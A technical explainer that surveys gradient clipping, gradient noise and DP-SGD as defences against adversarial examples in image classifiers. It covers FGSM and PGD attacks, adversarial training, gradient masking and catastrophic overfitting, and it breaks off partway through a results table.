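# Noise, clipping and smoothing of gradients as defences against adversarial examples

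## How attacks use gradients, and which gradients a defence can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly tell, and AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network of the time, labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. Most methods for finding such changes use gradients. They compute how the model's error responds to each part of the input, then change the input in the direction that increases the error.

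If attacks need gradients, a defender might add noise to them, clip them (cap their size), or smooth the function they come from. Researchers have tried all three, both on the gradients used to train a model and on those an attacker follows. Some of these defences make the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Others only make the harmful changes harder to find, which helps until the attacker searches in another way, but their reported results can look just as good.

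### Two gradients of one loss

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label from a fixed list. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The scores depend on x and on the network's weights θ, often millions of numbers, which are learned in training. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It is near zero when that probability is near 1, and grows as the probability falls.

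The loss depends on both the weights and the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. The weight gradient, ∇θL, contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training averages this gradient over a batch of examples, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The input gradient, ∇ₓL, has one number for each input value, showing which way to change that value to increase the loss. Ordinary training doesn't use it, but attackers do, because they can change the pixels of a picture they submit to a finished network but not the network's weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a network, computes both the input gradient and the weight gradient.

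"Gradient clipping" and "gradient noise" can refer to changes to either the weight gradient or the input gradient. Clipping the weight gradient changes which network training produces, but the attacker then differentiates that network without clipping. Clipping the input gradient interferes with the attacker's calculation without changing the network's outputs.

### How far a small change can move the loss

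The perturbation size ε is the largest change an attacker may make, as measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so every value may move by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which may not exceed ε. The customary test on CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour photographs in ten classes, allows ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

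How much can an attacker achieve within such a limit? Write δ for the change to the input and gᵢ for the i-th entry of the input gradient. For small changes the loss behaves nearly like a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Under the ℓ∞ limit each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, independently of the rest. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then contributes ε|gᵢ|. Adding up the contributions gives

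largest rise in loss ≈ ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Under an ℓ2 limit the attacker does best by pointing δ straight along the gradient, and the largest rise is about ε ‖∇ₓL‖₂. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general rule: a limit in the ℓp norm goes with the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

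A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 inputs. Suppose that every partial derivative is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. The ℓ1 norm is then 30.72, and with ε = 8/255 the attacker can raise the loss by about 0.96. Now let the change have the same size at every pixel but random signs. Each pixel contributes plus or minus 0.00031, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. It comes to about 0.017. If the network had given the correct label a probability of 70%, the aligned change would cut that to about 27%, while the random one would shift it by roughly one percentage point. (In ℓ2 terms the same gradient has length 0.55, so an attacker with ε = 0.5, a common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10, could raise the loss by about 0.28.)

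The factor of 55 between the aligned and the random change explains why small adversarial changes can cause more errors than much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with less than a tenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to show how many small input changes can add up to a large change in output. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn, which grows with n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this rate by accounting for how networks are initialised. Weights start smaller when each unit has more inputs,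 so the damage an attack can do grows with the square root of the input dimension. They proved this for a wide class of standard networks before training, and found in experiments that the dependence persists after training, though strong regularisation weakens it.

The straight-line estimate is exact only for infinitely small changes, and the evidence on how well it holds at realistic sizes is mixed. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the first-order term dominated. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treated the network as linear over the whole step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks made of many linear pieces, and found that the path from an image to its adversarial counterpart crosses several pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. These findings are compatible if the slopes differ little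 from one piece to the next, because the initial slope is then roughly right along the whole path. But this isn't guaranteed. A network can be almost flat at x and steep a short distance away, in which case the estimate is far too low.

### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, simply makes the change that the estimate recommends:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

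FGSM takes one gradient computation. For a linear classifier, it finds the worst possible change for a given ε. At ε = 0.25, it raised such a classifier's error from 1.6% to 99% in telling handwritten 3s from 7s. That ε is large, but people can still read the digits because they are nearly pure black and white. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made against it.

One long step can overshoot when the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

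xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the result back inside the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, Π cuts each pixel's total change back to at most ε. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked whether the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were close together, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up reasonably well for networks like theirs, whose gradients are informative, but it gives no assurance about networks with uninformative gradients.

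FGSM and PGD in this form are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, but not the random numbers drawn at run time. Few real attackers know this much. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2025), the main reason to test under this assumption is to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example using their own model and submits it to the target, without needing access to the target's weights. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes.

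A gradient-free attack uses only the target's outputs. In the simplest version, the attacker estimates the input gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time and recording how the loss changes. This takes 120,001 queries for a single colour image of 200 × 200 pixels, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). An attack of any of these kinds is adaptive if its author designed it with full knowledge of the defence.

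### Adversarial training as the baseline

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a contest between two players:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, the procedure runs PGD against the current network, using the input gradient, to approximate the inner maximum. It then computes the weight gradient at the altered images and uses it to update the weights. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update reduces the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the inner search has found the true maximum. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments.

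Goodfellow and colleagues had made the idea practical with FGSM, on handwritten digits. Training on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a control relevant to every noise-based defence, they trained the same kind of network with random changes of the same size instead of adversarial ones. Its error on FGSM examples was 86.2% when each pixel moved by exactly plus or minus ε, and 90.4% when the noise was uniform between those limits. Random noise almost never points along the gradient, so training on it rarely exposes a network to the changes that cause errors.

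The measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated perturbation size. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. When trained on FGSM alone at this perturbation size, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD.

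This failure persists because one-step training is an attractive way to save compute. Mucsányi and colleagues put the compute for adversarial training with T attack steps at T + 1 times that of ordinary training, so ten steps take at least eleven times as much. Researchers call the sudden collapse of one-step training "catastrophic overfitting", and they are still working on it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the method reached 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The only better result in the paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison came from a multi-step method that used several times the compute.

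Larger networks and large amounts of artificially generated training data have made multi-step training produce much more robust models. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, where the most robust CIFAR-10 network has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 lose an average of 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

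The highest achievable robust accuracy is not known exactly, but it is probably below 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people the altered images that its best network got wrong, and they misclassified many of them too. Evidently, a change of 8/255 can make some of these tiny images hard for anyone to recognise.

### Three ways to interfere

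A defence that works on gradients can change how the network learns its weights, flatten the loss around each input, or hide the gradient from the attacker.

A defence can change how the network learns by clipping the weight gradients, adding noise to them, or both. People mostly do this for other reasons, such as to stabilise training or protect the privacy of the training data. These changes don't act directly on the input gradient. They can make the network more robust only indirectly, by steering training towards weights for which the loss is less steep in x, and there is no general reason to expect that.

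Flattening the loss reduces the input gradient itself. In the worked example, halving every partial derivative would halve the attainable rise in loss, from 0.96 to 0.48. Adversarial training is one way to flatten the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples amounts to adding a penalty proportional to the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. If the loss stays low everywhere within ε of an input, no attack of that size succeeds, whatever method the attacker uses. But this is a demanding condition, and a small gradient at x itself does not establish it.

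A defence can hide the gradient from an attacker while leaving the network's decisions essentially unchanged, and adding a rounding step is enough to do this. The output of a rounding function is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation through it gives no useful gradient. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes this effect in heavily quantised networks, which store and process numbers at low precision to save memory. Gradient attacks on these networks stall, but an attacker can build the adversarial example on a smooth full-precision model and then use it against the quantised one.

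### Gradient masking and its warning signs

This last condition is called gradient masking. The input gradient no longer helps an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the term for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One of their examples is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Its output jumps from one label to another, so there is no slope to follow. They objected that a model remains sensitive in the same directions even when its gradients no longer show them. An attacker can train a substitute on the model's outputs and use the substitute's gradients to find those directions.

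One of their experiments shows that flattening the loss can easily end up only masking gradients. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples of size 0.15 and attacked it at size 0.3. FGSM on the classifier itself succeeded on 10% of the images, while FGSM examples built on a substitute succeeded on 39%. Training had flattened the loss close to each image, which made the gradient there a poor guide for FGSM, but the loss was still steep further out, within the range of the attack. When they trained at size 0.3 instead, both attacks at that size succeeded only about 1% of the time, so the same training method did protect against both.

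A defence can also mask gradients because of how it is built. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this case obfuscated gradients, to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training. They trace it to operations without a correct derivative, randomness at run time, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attackers can get around each of these. For example, BPDA runs the real defence forwards and a differentiable stand-in backwards, and EOT averages gradients over many random draws. Of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one in part. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, one of the two exceptions, kept 47% robust accuracy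 on CIFAR-10.

They also list five warning signs. Each is a test result that should not occur if the attack is doing its job.

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative white-box attack is strictly stronger than a single step, so if PGD does worse than FGSM, it has probably got stuck somewhere that the gradient offers no way out of.
- Black-box attacks, which do without the target's gradient, succeed more often than white-box attacks. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and has the gradient as well. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradient is misleading.
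- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation size fail to reach 100% success. Without a limit the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the different correct labels. Any accuracy that survives is a failure of the search.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the allowed region. In the worked example a random change was 55 times weaker than an aligned one, so a win for random search means that the supposedly aligned change was not aligned.
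- A larger perturbation size does not bring more success. Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one, so the success rate should climb as the limit grows.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues behaves as expected in the first two respects. Its accuracy was lower under PGD than under FGSM. With seven-step PGD, its accuracy was 64.2% on examples transferred from a separately trained copy and 50.0% when the attack was run on the network directly.

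Researchers still check new defences against the list. *MPD-SGR* (2025) does so for spiking networks. Units in these networks communicate in discrete pulses, so even training requires artificial derivatives, and masking is an obvious suspicion. The paper reports that PGD beat FGSM throughout and concludes that its gradients are sound. Athalye and colleagues had warned, however, that the five behaviours on the list may not characterise every case of masking.

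## Clipping weight gradients during training

Gradient clipping limits the length of the weight gradient before training uses it to update the network. If g is the gradient and C is the greatest length allowed, training uses

g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is usually the ℓ2 norm. A gradient shorter than C passes through unchanged. With C = 1, the rule multiplies a gradient of length 5 by 1/5, so it keeps its direction but has length 1.

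Most training code applies the rule once per step, to the average gradient of the batch. The alternative is to clip each example's gradient and then take the average, which can give a very different step. For example, in a network with two weights, three examples in a batch of four might have the gradient (1, 0) and the fourth (0, 97). The average is (0.75, 24.25), and clipping it to length 1 gives about (0.03, 1.00), which is almost entirely in the direction of the fourth example's gradient. Clipping each example first gives (0.75, 0.25), where the fourth example counts no more than any other. Per-example clipping takes more computation. It has mainly been used in DP-SGD, a training method that protects the privacy of the training data and also adds noise.

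People clip gradients mainly to keep training stable, because a single unusual batch can otherwise change the weights too much. This is a particular risk when gradient noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough for the variance to be infinite. Averaging more examples then doesn't reliably reduce the noise. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, proved that a form of per-example clipping restores the benefit of averaging. If the noise has a finite p-th moment, with p between 1 and 2, the expected squared error of their estimate shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2(p−1)/p) for a batch of n examples. This rate is 1/n for p = 2 and n^(−2/3) for p = 1.5. Their method also trained an image classifier better than ordinary clipping did, but neither result concerns adversarial attacks.

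### Short steps and steep slopes

With plain gradient descent and a learning rate η, clipping limits each step to a length of ηC. If η = 0.1 and C = 1, no step is longer than 0.1, but 10,000 steps can still move the weights 1,000 units from where they started. Clipping therefore puts little restriction on the network that training eventually produces, and the clipping rule doesn't involve the input gradient.

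A classifier with a single weight w, score wx and loss log(1 + e^(−ywx)), where y is 1 or −1, shows the problem. Changing x by one unit changes the score by w, so a larger w makes the score more sensitive to the input. If the classes are separable, training keeps increasing w because this reduces the loss. Clipping can slow the early steps, but the weight gradient shrinks as the loss falls, and clipping has no effect once the gradient is below the threshold C. In larger problems, per-example clipping can change where training settles, since it reduces the influence of some examples more than others, but nothing in the rule favours weights that make the loss flatter in x.

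There is a real mathematical link between the two gradients, which might seem to give clipping a way to help. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, so the derivatives with respect to x and W₁ share a factor. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this to show that

‖∇ₓf‖₂ ≤ (‖W₁‖₂ / ‖x‖₂) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖₂

where f is the network's output. If the output barely responds to the first-layer weights, it barely responds to the input either, provided that W₁ is not too large. Ma and Ying also found a strong correlation between the sizes of the weight and input derivatives in trained networks.

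But the inequality is about the network's actual derivatives, and clipping only rescales the gradient used to update the weights. If the gradient has length 50 and training clips it to 1, the loss is just as steep as before. The networks with small derivatives in Ma and Ying's experiments were trained with high learning rates and small batches, which make it hard for training to settle in a sharp minimum. Clipping shortens the longest steps, so it might even weaken this effect.

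The few direct measurements of clipping in ordinary training are mixed. DP-SGD also adds noise that grows with the clipping threshold C, so its results don't isolate the effect of clipping. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) attributes the robustness gains it saw at larger values of C mainly to that noise. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes networks trained with per-example clipping and no noise on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One test used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network. Clipping at C = 1 reduced the change needed for complete success from 1.21 to 1.11 on one network but raised it from 1.20 to 1.41 on the other. Under a gradient-free attack of ℓ2 size 1, clipping increased the attacker's success rate on the first network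 from 27.5% to 38.0% and made almost no difference on the second. At size 2, clipping reduced the success rate from 79.4% to 71.3% on the first network and from 83.2% to 65.2% on the second, but most attacks still succeeded.

### Vision transformers that cannot train without clipping

Clipping appears to help far more in one set of adversarial training results. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and use attention to combine information across them. They took networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs and trained them for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) on adversarial examples from ten-step PGD, clipping the gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with ε = 8/255. The first three networks are transformers,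 and the last two are convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

| Network | Clean accuracy without clipping | Clean accuracy with clipping | AutoAttack accuracy without clipping | AutoAttack accuracy with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 10.00 | 85.53 | 10.00 | 48.33 |
| DeiT-S | 10.00 | 84.13 | 10.00 | 47.26 |
| Swin-B | 82.42 | 83.75 | 44.90 | 45.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.47 | 83.14 | 49.02 | 49.19 |
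| WRN-50-2 | 86.09 | 85.98 | 51.33 | 51.05 |

Clipping raised ViT-B's robust accuracy by 38 points. Without clipping, its clean and robust accuracy were both exactly 10%, the score of a network that gives every picture the same label. AutoAttack could not reduce that score, presumably because the output no longer depended on the picture. Clipping made it possible to train a working classifier, and adversarial training made that classifier robust.

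Mo and colleagues traced the failure to exploding gradients, whose length shot up at the start of training. Backpropagation multiplies together the derivatives of successive layers, so moderate growth in each layer can produce an enormous gradient. If each of twelve layers makes the gradient 1.5 times as long, together they make it about 130 times as long. Starting from a network trained only on ordinary photographs probably adds to the problem, because its loss on the first adversarial examples will be very high. At the learning rate of 0.1 that they used, a gradient of length 1,000 would move the weights by 100 units in one plain gradient step and could destroy what the network had learned. Clipping the gradient to length 1 would reduce that step to 0.1 units.

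The other three networks can train without clipping, so they better show its effect on robustness itself. The differences are +0.38, +0.17 and −0.28 points. Mo and colleagues call the improvement for Swin-B notable, and it was a full point on Imagenette, a ten-class selection of larger photographs, but they gave no error bars. In the benchmark results that *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reproduces, multi-step training of a smaller network had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between random seeds. The Swin-B gain may therefore be real, but it is small. The convolutional networks show no consistent gain, and Mo and colleagues conclude that clipping has almost no effect on their robustness.

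### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training, is harder to notice because clean accuracy stays high and the network continues to resist FGSM. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which named the problem, described accuracy under PGD dropping to 0%, even on the training images. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a large convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 4/255 kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε. When the researchers trained and tested at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%, but clean accuracy was 84.89%, higher than for any of the three one-step methods in the comparison that remained robust.

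FGSM training uses only one altered version of each image. Training can reduce the loss on that version by making the network less sensitive throughout the allowed region, as intended. It can also do this by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image x leads FGSM to a harmless point. The FGSM examples are then no longer adversarial, and training continues on effectively clean images.

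Measurements from two papers support this account. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) compared the direction of each pixel change in FGSM with its direction in ten-step PGD. The two disagreed on 17.58% of the values in the epoch before the collapse and on 48.53% in the epoch after it. Randomly chosen directions would disagree on 50%, so the FGSM change had become little better than random noise. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that the length of the input gradient increased about sixfold at the collapse. FGSM should then have done six times as much damage, according to the straight-line estimate. It did less because the loss had become so curved that its slope at x no longer predicted its value at distance ε.

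This is gradient masking that the network learns during training. Athalye and colleagues' first warning sign, a one-step attack beating an iterative one, doesn't catch it because PGD still beats FGSM. A weak iterative attack can also miss it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, robust accuracy measured using PGD with three small steps rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the same model.

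The network may also be learning to infer the label from the perturbation, since FGSM uses the correct label to compute it. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) suggested that the network begins to learn the adversarial pattern itself when the collapse occurs. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares this behaviour with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger.

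The likelihood of collapse depends on the network and its starting point. In experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, a compact vision transformer avoided it on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 16/255. But *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a Swin transformer with 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.78% under 100-step PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found FGSM surprisingly stable when training started from a pretrained network.

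### Clipping as a remedy for the collapse

Golgooni and colleagues measured how far the weights in three parts of a network moved in each epoch. They found a large jump in the epoch of the collapse, which gave them a reason to try clipping. They attributed the jump to the sign function in FGSM. If an entry of the input gradient changes from 0.0001 to −0.0001, the pixel's change switches from +ε to −ε, so a tiny change in the weights can greatly alter the training examples. Their mathematical argument that this causes huge updates is only heuristic, because it differentiates through the sign function, whereas the training procedure treats each adversarial example as fixed.

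The experiment trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs using FGSM from a random starting point, with ε = 8/255 and an attack step of 2ε. It used three random seeds for each clipping threshold and tested with 50-step PGD. The last two rows of the table come from the paper's main comparison, which used the same schedule but only two seeds, and did not use clipping as a remedy.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-50 accuracy (%) |
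|---|---|---|
| Clipped at 0.02, step 2ε | 46.67 ± 0.28 | 35.11 ± 0.04 |
| Clipped at 0.06, step 2ε | 69.04 ± 0.56 | 45.48 ± 0.17 |
| Clipped at 0.10, step 2ε | 78.23 ± 2.08 | 31.11 ± 22.00 |
| One-step, step 1.25ε | 84.32 ± 0.08 | 45.10 ± 0.56 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.88 ± 0.37 | 50.04 ± 0.79 |

The two lower thresholds probably prevented a collapse, because Golgooni and colleagues also show an unclipped run with the same attack step of 2ε that collapsed. At 0.02, however, the network learned too slowly to classify even clean images well. At 0.06, it was about as robust as an unclipped network trained with a smaller attack step, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower. At 0.10, the three runs averaged 31.11% with a wide spread, and the best reached 48.51%, so at least one did badly. Even the best run was below the average for ten-step training. Golgooni and colleagues presented these as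 initial results and reported no AutoAttack test of the clipped networks.

No published result from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that clipping alone raises robust accuracy under a strong attack. *SORA* (2026) surveys remedies for catastrophic overfitting, including random starts, regularisation and attack steps of varying size. The 2026 work by Nobile and Grohs on per-example clipping measures training performance without attacks. The sizeable gains in older work come from cases where clipping rescued training that would otherwise have failed.

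Clipping may also be an unreliable remedy. Li, Wu and colleagues found that the average length of the individual examples' weight gradients rose sharply at the moment of collapse. Large gradients that point in different directions can cancel in the batch average, in which case clipping the average does not limit them. They also tried a learning rate ten times lower, which shortens every step, but this only delayed the collapse. They succeeded by restricting the direction of the updates. They recorded the weights early in training, before any collapse, then confined updates to an 80-dimensional space derived from those records. This raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 43.89%.

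*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* compares the weights after a collapse with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77%. The loss therefore does almost nothing to pull the weights back, and many small steps can cause the same drift as one large step. If this is right, the exploding gradients could be as much a result of the collapse as its cause, and clipping them would come too late to prevent it.

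The paper's own safeguard undoes the drift by resetting the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls too far below its best value. In one run, a reset after a fall of more than 8 points gave a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had also begun to drift, and the same run ended at 7.94%.

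## Adding noise to clipped weight gradients

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) clips each example's weight gradient and adds random noise to keep a model from revealing its training data. Google and Meta have used it in their machine-learning services, according to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026). Researchers who tested its effect on robustness to adversarial examples have reached opposite conclusions.

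Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about B training examples.
2. Compute the weight gradient gᵢ of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by B and update the weights with learning rate η.

In one line, the update is

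θ ← θ − (η/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖₂) + σC·z ]

where z contains one standard normal random number for each weight, and σ is called the noise multiplier.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C. The noise is proportional to C so that it can hide a change of that size. The noise can easily be larger than the sum itself. In a network with 400,000 weights, with σ = 1.3, C = 1 and B = 256, the noise vector has a length of about 822, while the sum of 256 clipped gradients has a length of at most 256. Training still works because the noise takes a new random direction at every step. Over T steps, its total effect grows only in proportion to √T, while the effect of a consistent gradient grows in proportion to T.

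### What the privacy guarantee covers

Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ eᵇ · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + q

Here b is the privacy budget, and q is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001. A smaller budget gives stronger privacy. With b = 2, including one person's record can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance q. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* gives the example of a patient called Jane Smith. If her record hardly affects what the model learns, the model can't have memorised it.

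This inequality compares models trained on different data. An adversarial example involves one finished model and a change to its input, about which the inequality implies nothing. The guarantee also survives any later processing that makes no further use of the training data, a standard property that Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, use in their own method. Someone could therefore take a privately trained image classifier and add a rule that changes the label whenever the top-left pixel has an odd value. The model would be just as private as before, but a change of 1/255 to one pixel would flip its answer. (A separate technique applies the mathematics of differential privacy to an image's pixels instead of to training examples, and it does limit the effect of input changes.)

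DP-SGD draws all its random numbers during training, so the finished network always gives the same output for a given input. Like clipping, the noise can make a network more robust only by leading training to better weights.

There was already some reason to think that noise could lead to better weights. In *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) added noise to gradients purely to help training. Their noise fades, with variance a/(1 + t)^γ at step t for constants a and γ. With γ = 0.5, the variance is a tenth of its initial value by step 99. *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) reports that this made networks less dependent on a good starting point, and that Neelakantan and colleagues suspected that the noise helps training escape local minima and find new ones. But Neelakantan and colleagues were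 studying how well networks learn, and the noise in DP-SGD doesn't fade if σ and C stay the same.

### Private networks under attack

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and with DP-SGD, using σ = 1.3 and C = 1 for a privacy budget below 5. The ordinary network classified 99.1% of clean digits correctly, and the private network 96.5%. Under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.1, their accuracy fell to 80.4% and 60.9%, so the attack caused errors on about 19% of the digits the ordinary network had classified correctly and 37% of those the private network had. At ε = 0.3, it caused errors on nearly all of them for both networks.

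The private network also did worse on tests that didn't use PGD. Tursynbek and colleagues estimated the average ℓ2 distance from the digits to the decision boundary by treating each network as linear. It was 1.965 for the ordinary network and 1.654 for the private one. They also tested both networks on MNIST-C, a set of digits with ordinary defects such as blur and fog. The ordinary network averaged 90.7% accuracy and the private one 74.7%. On digits with altered brightness, the private network's accuracy was 27.6%, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary network. Gradient masking can't distort the MNIST-C comparisons, because the defects were made without using gradients.

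To separate the effects of noise and clipping, Tursynbek and colleagues first increased σ while keeping C fixed, and robustness fell. It also fell when they increased C in the usual way, which increases the noise as well. When they varied C only in the clipping step and kept the noise fixed, lower thresholds gave less robust networks. However, lowering C from 1 to 0.1 can make the clipped gradients ten times shorter while the noise stays the same. The third experiment therefore also changed the ratio of noise to gradient, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

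Some settings seemed to improve robustness. At C = 3, accuracy under FGSM levelled off at large ε, and higher thresholds made it level off at a higher accuracy. Tursynbek and colleagues attributed this to the extra noise, citing the earlier work on gradient noise. But they showed the effect only under FGSM, which takes a single long step and can miss adversarial examples. Accuracy that levels off as ε grows is also a warning sign of gradient masking.

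### Tracing the apparent gain to masked gradients

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger followed this up in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*. They trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, a version of the classic digit-recognition network LeNet and a custom design, with many combinations of σ and C. With σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10, PGD at ε = 0.3 stalled on the custom network after about ten steps, well short of complete success. PGD never stalled on LeNet.

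They then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's output labels. The table gives its success rate for changes of ℓ2 size 1, on 1,000 digits that the network under attack had classified correctly. The second column is σC, the standard deviation of the noise in each entry of the summed gradient.

| Training | Noise (σC) | Attack success, custom network (%) | Attack success, LeNet (%) |
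|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 19.1 | 27.5 |
| σ = 0, C = 10 | 0 | 17.0 | 41.2 |
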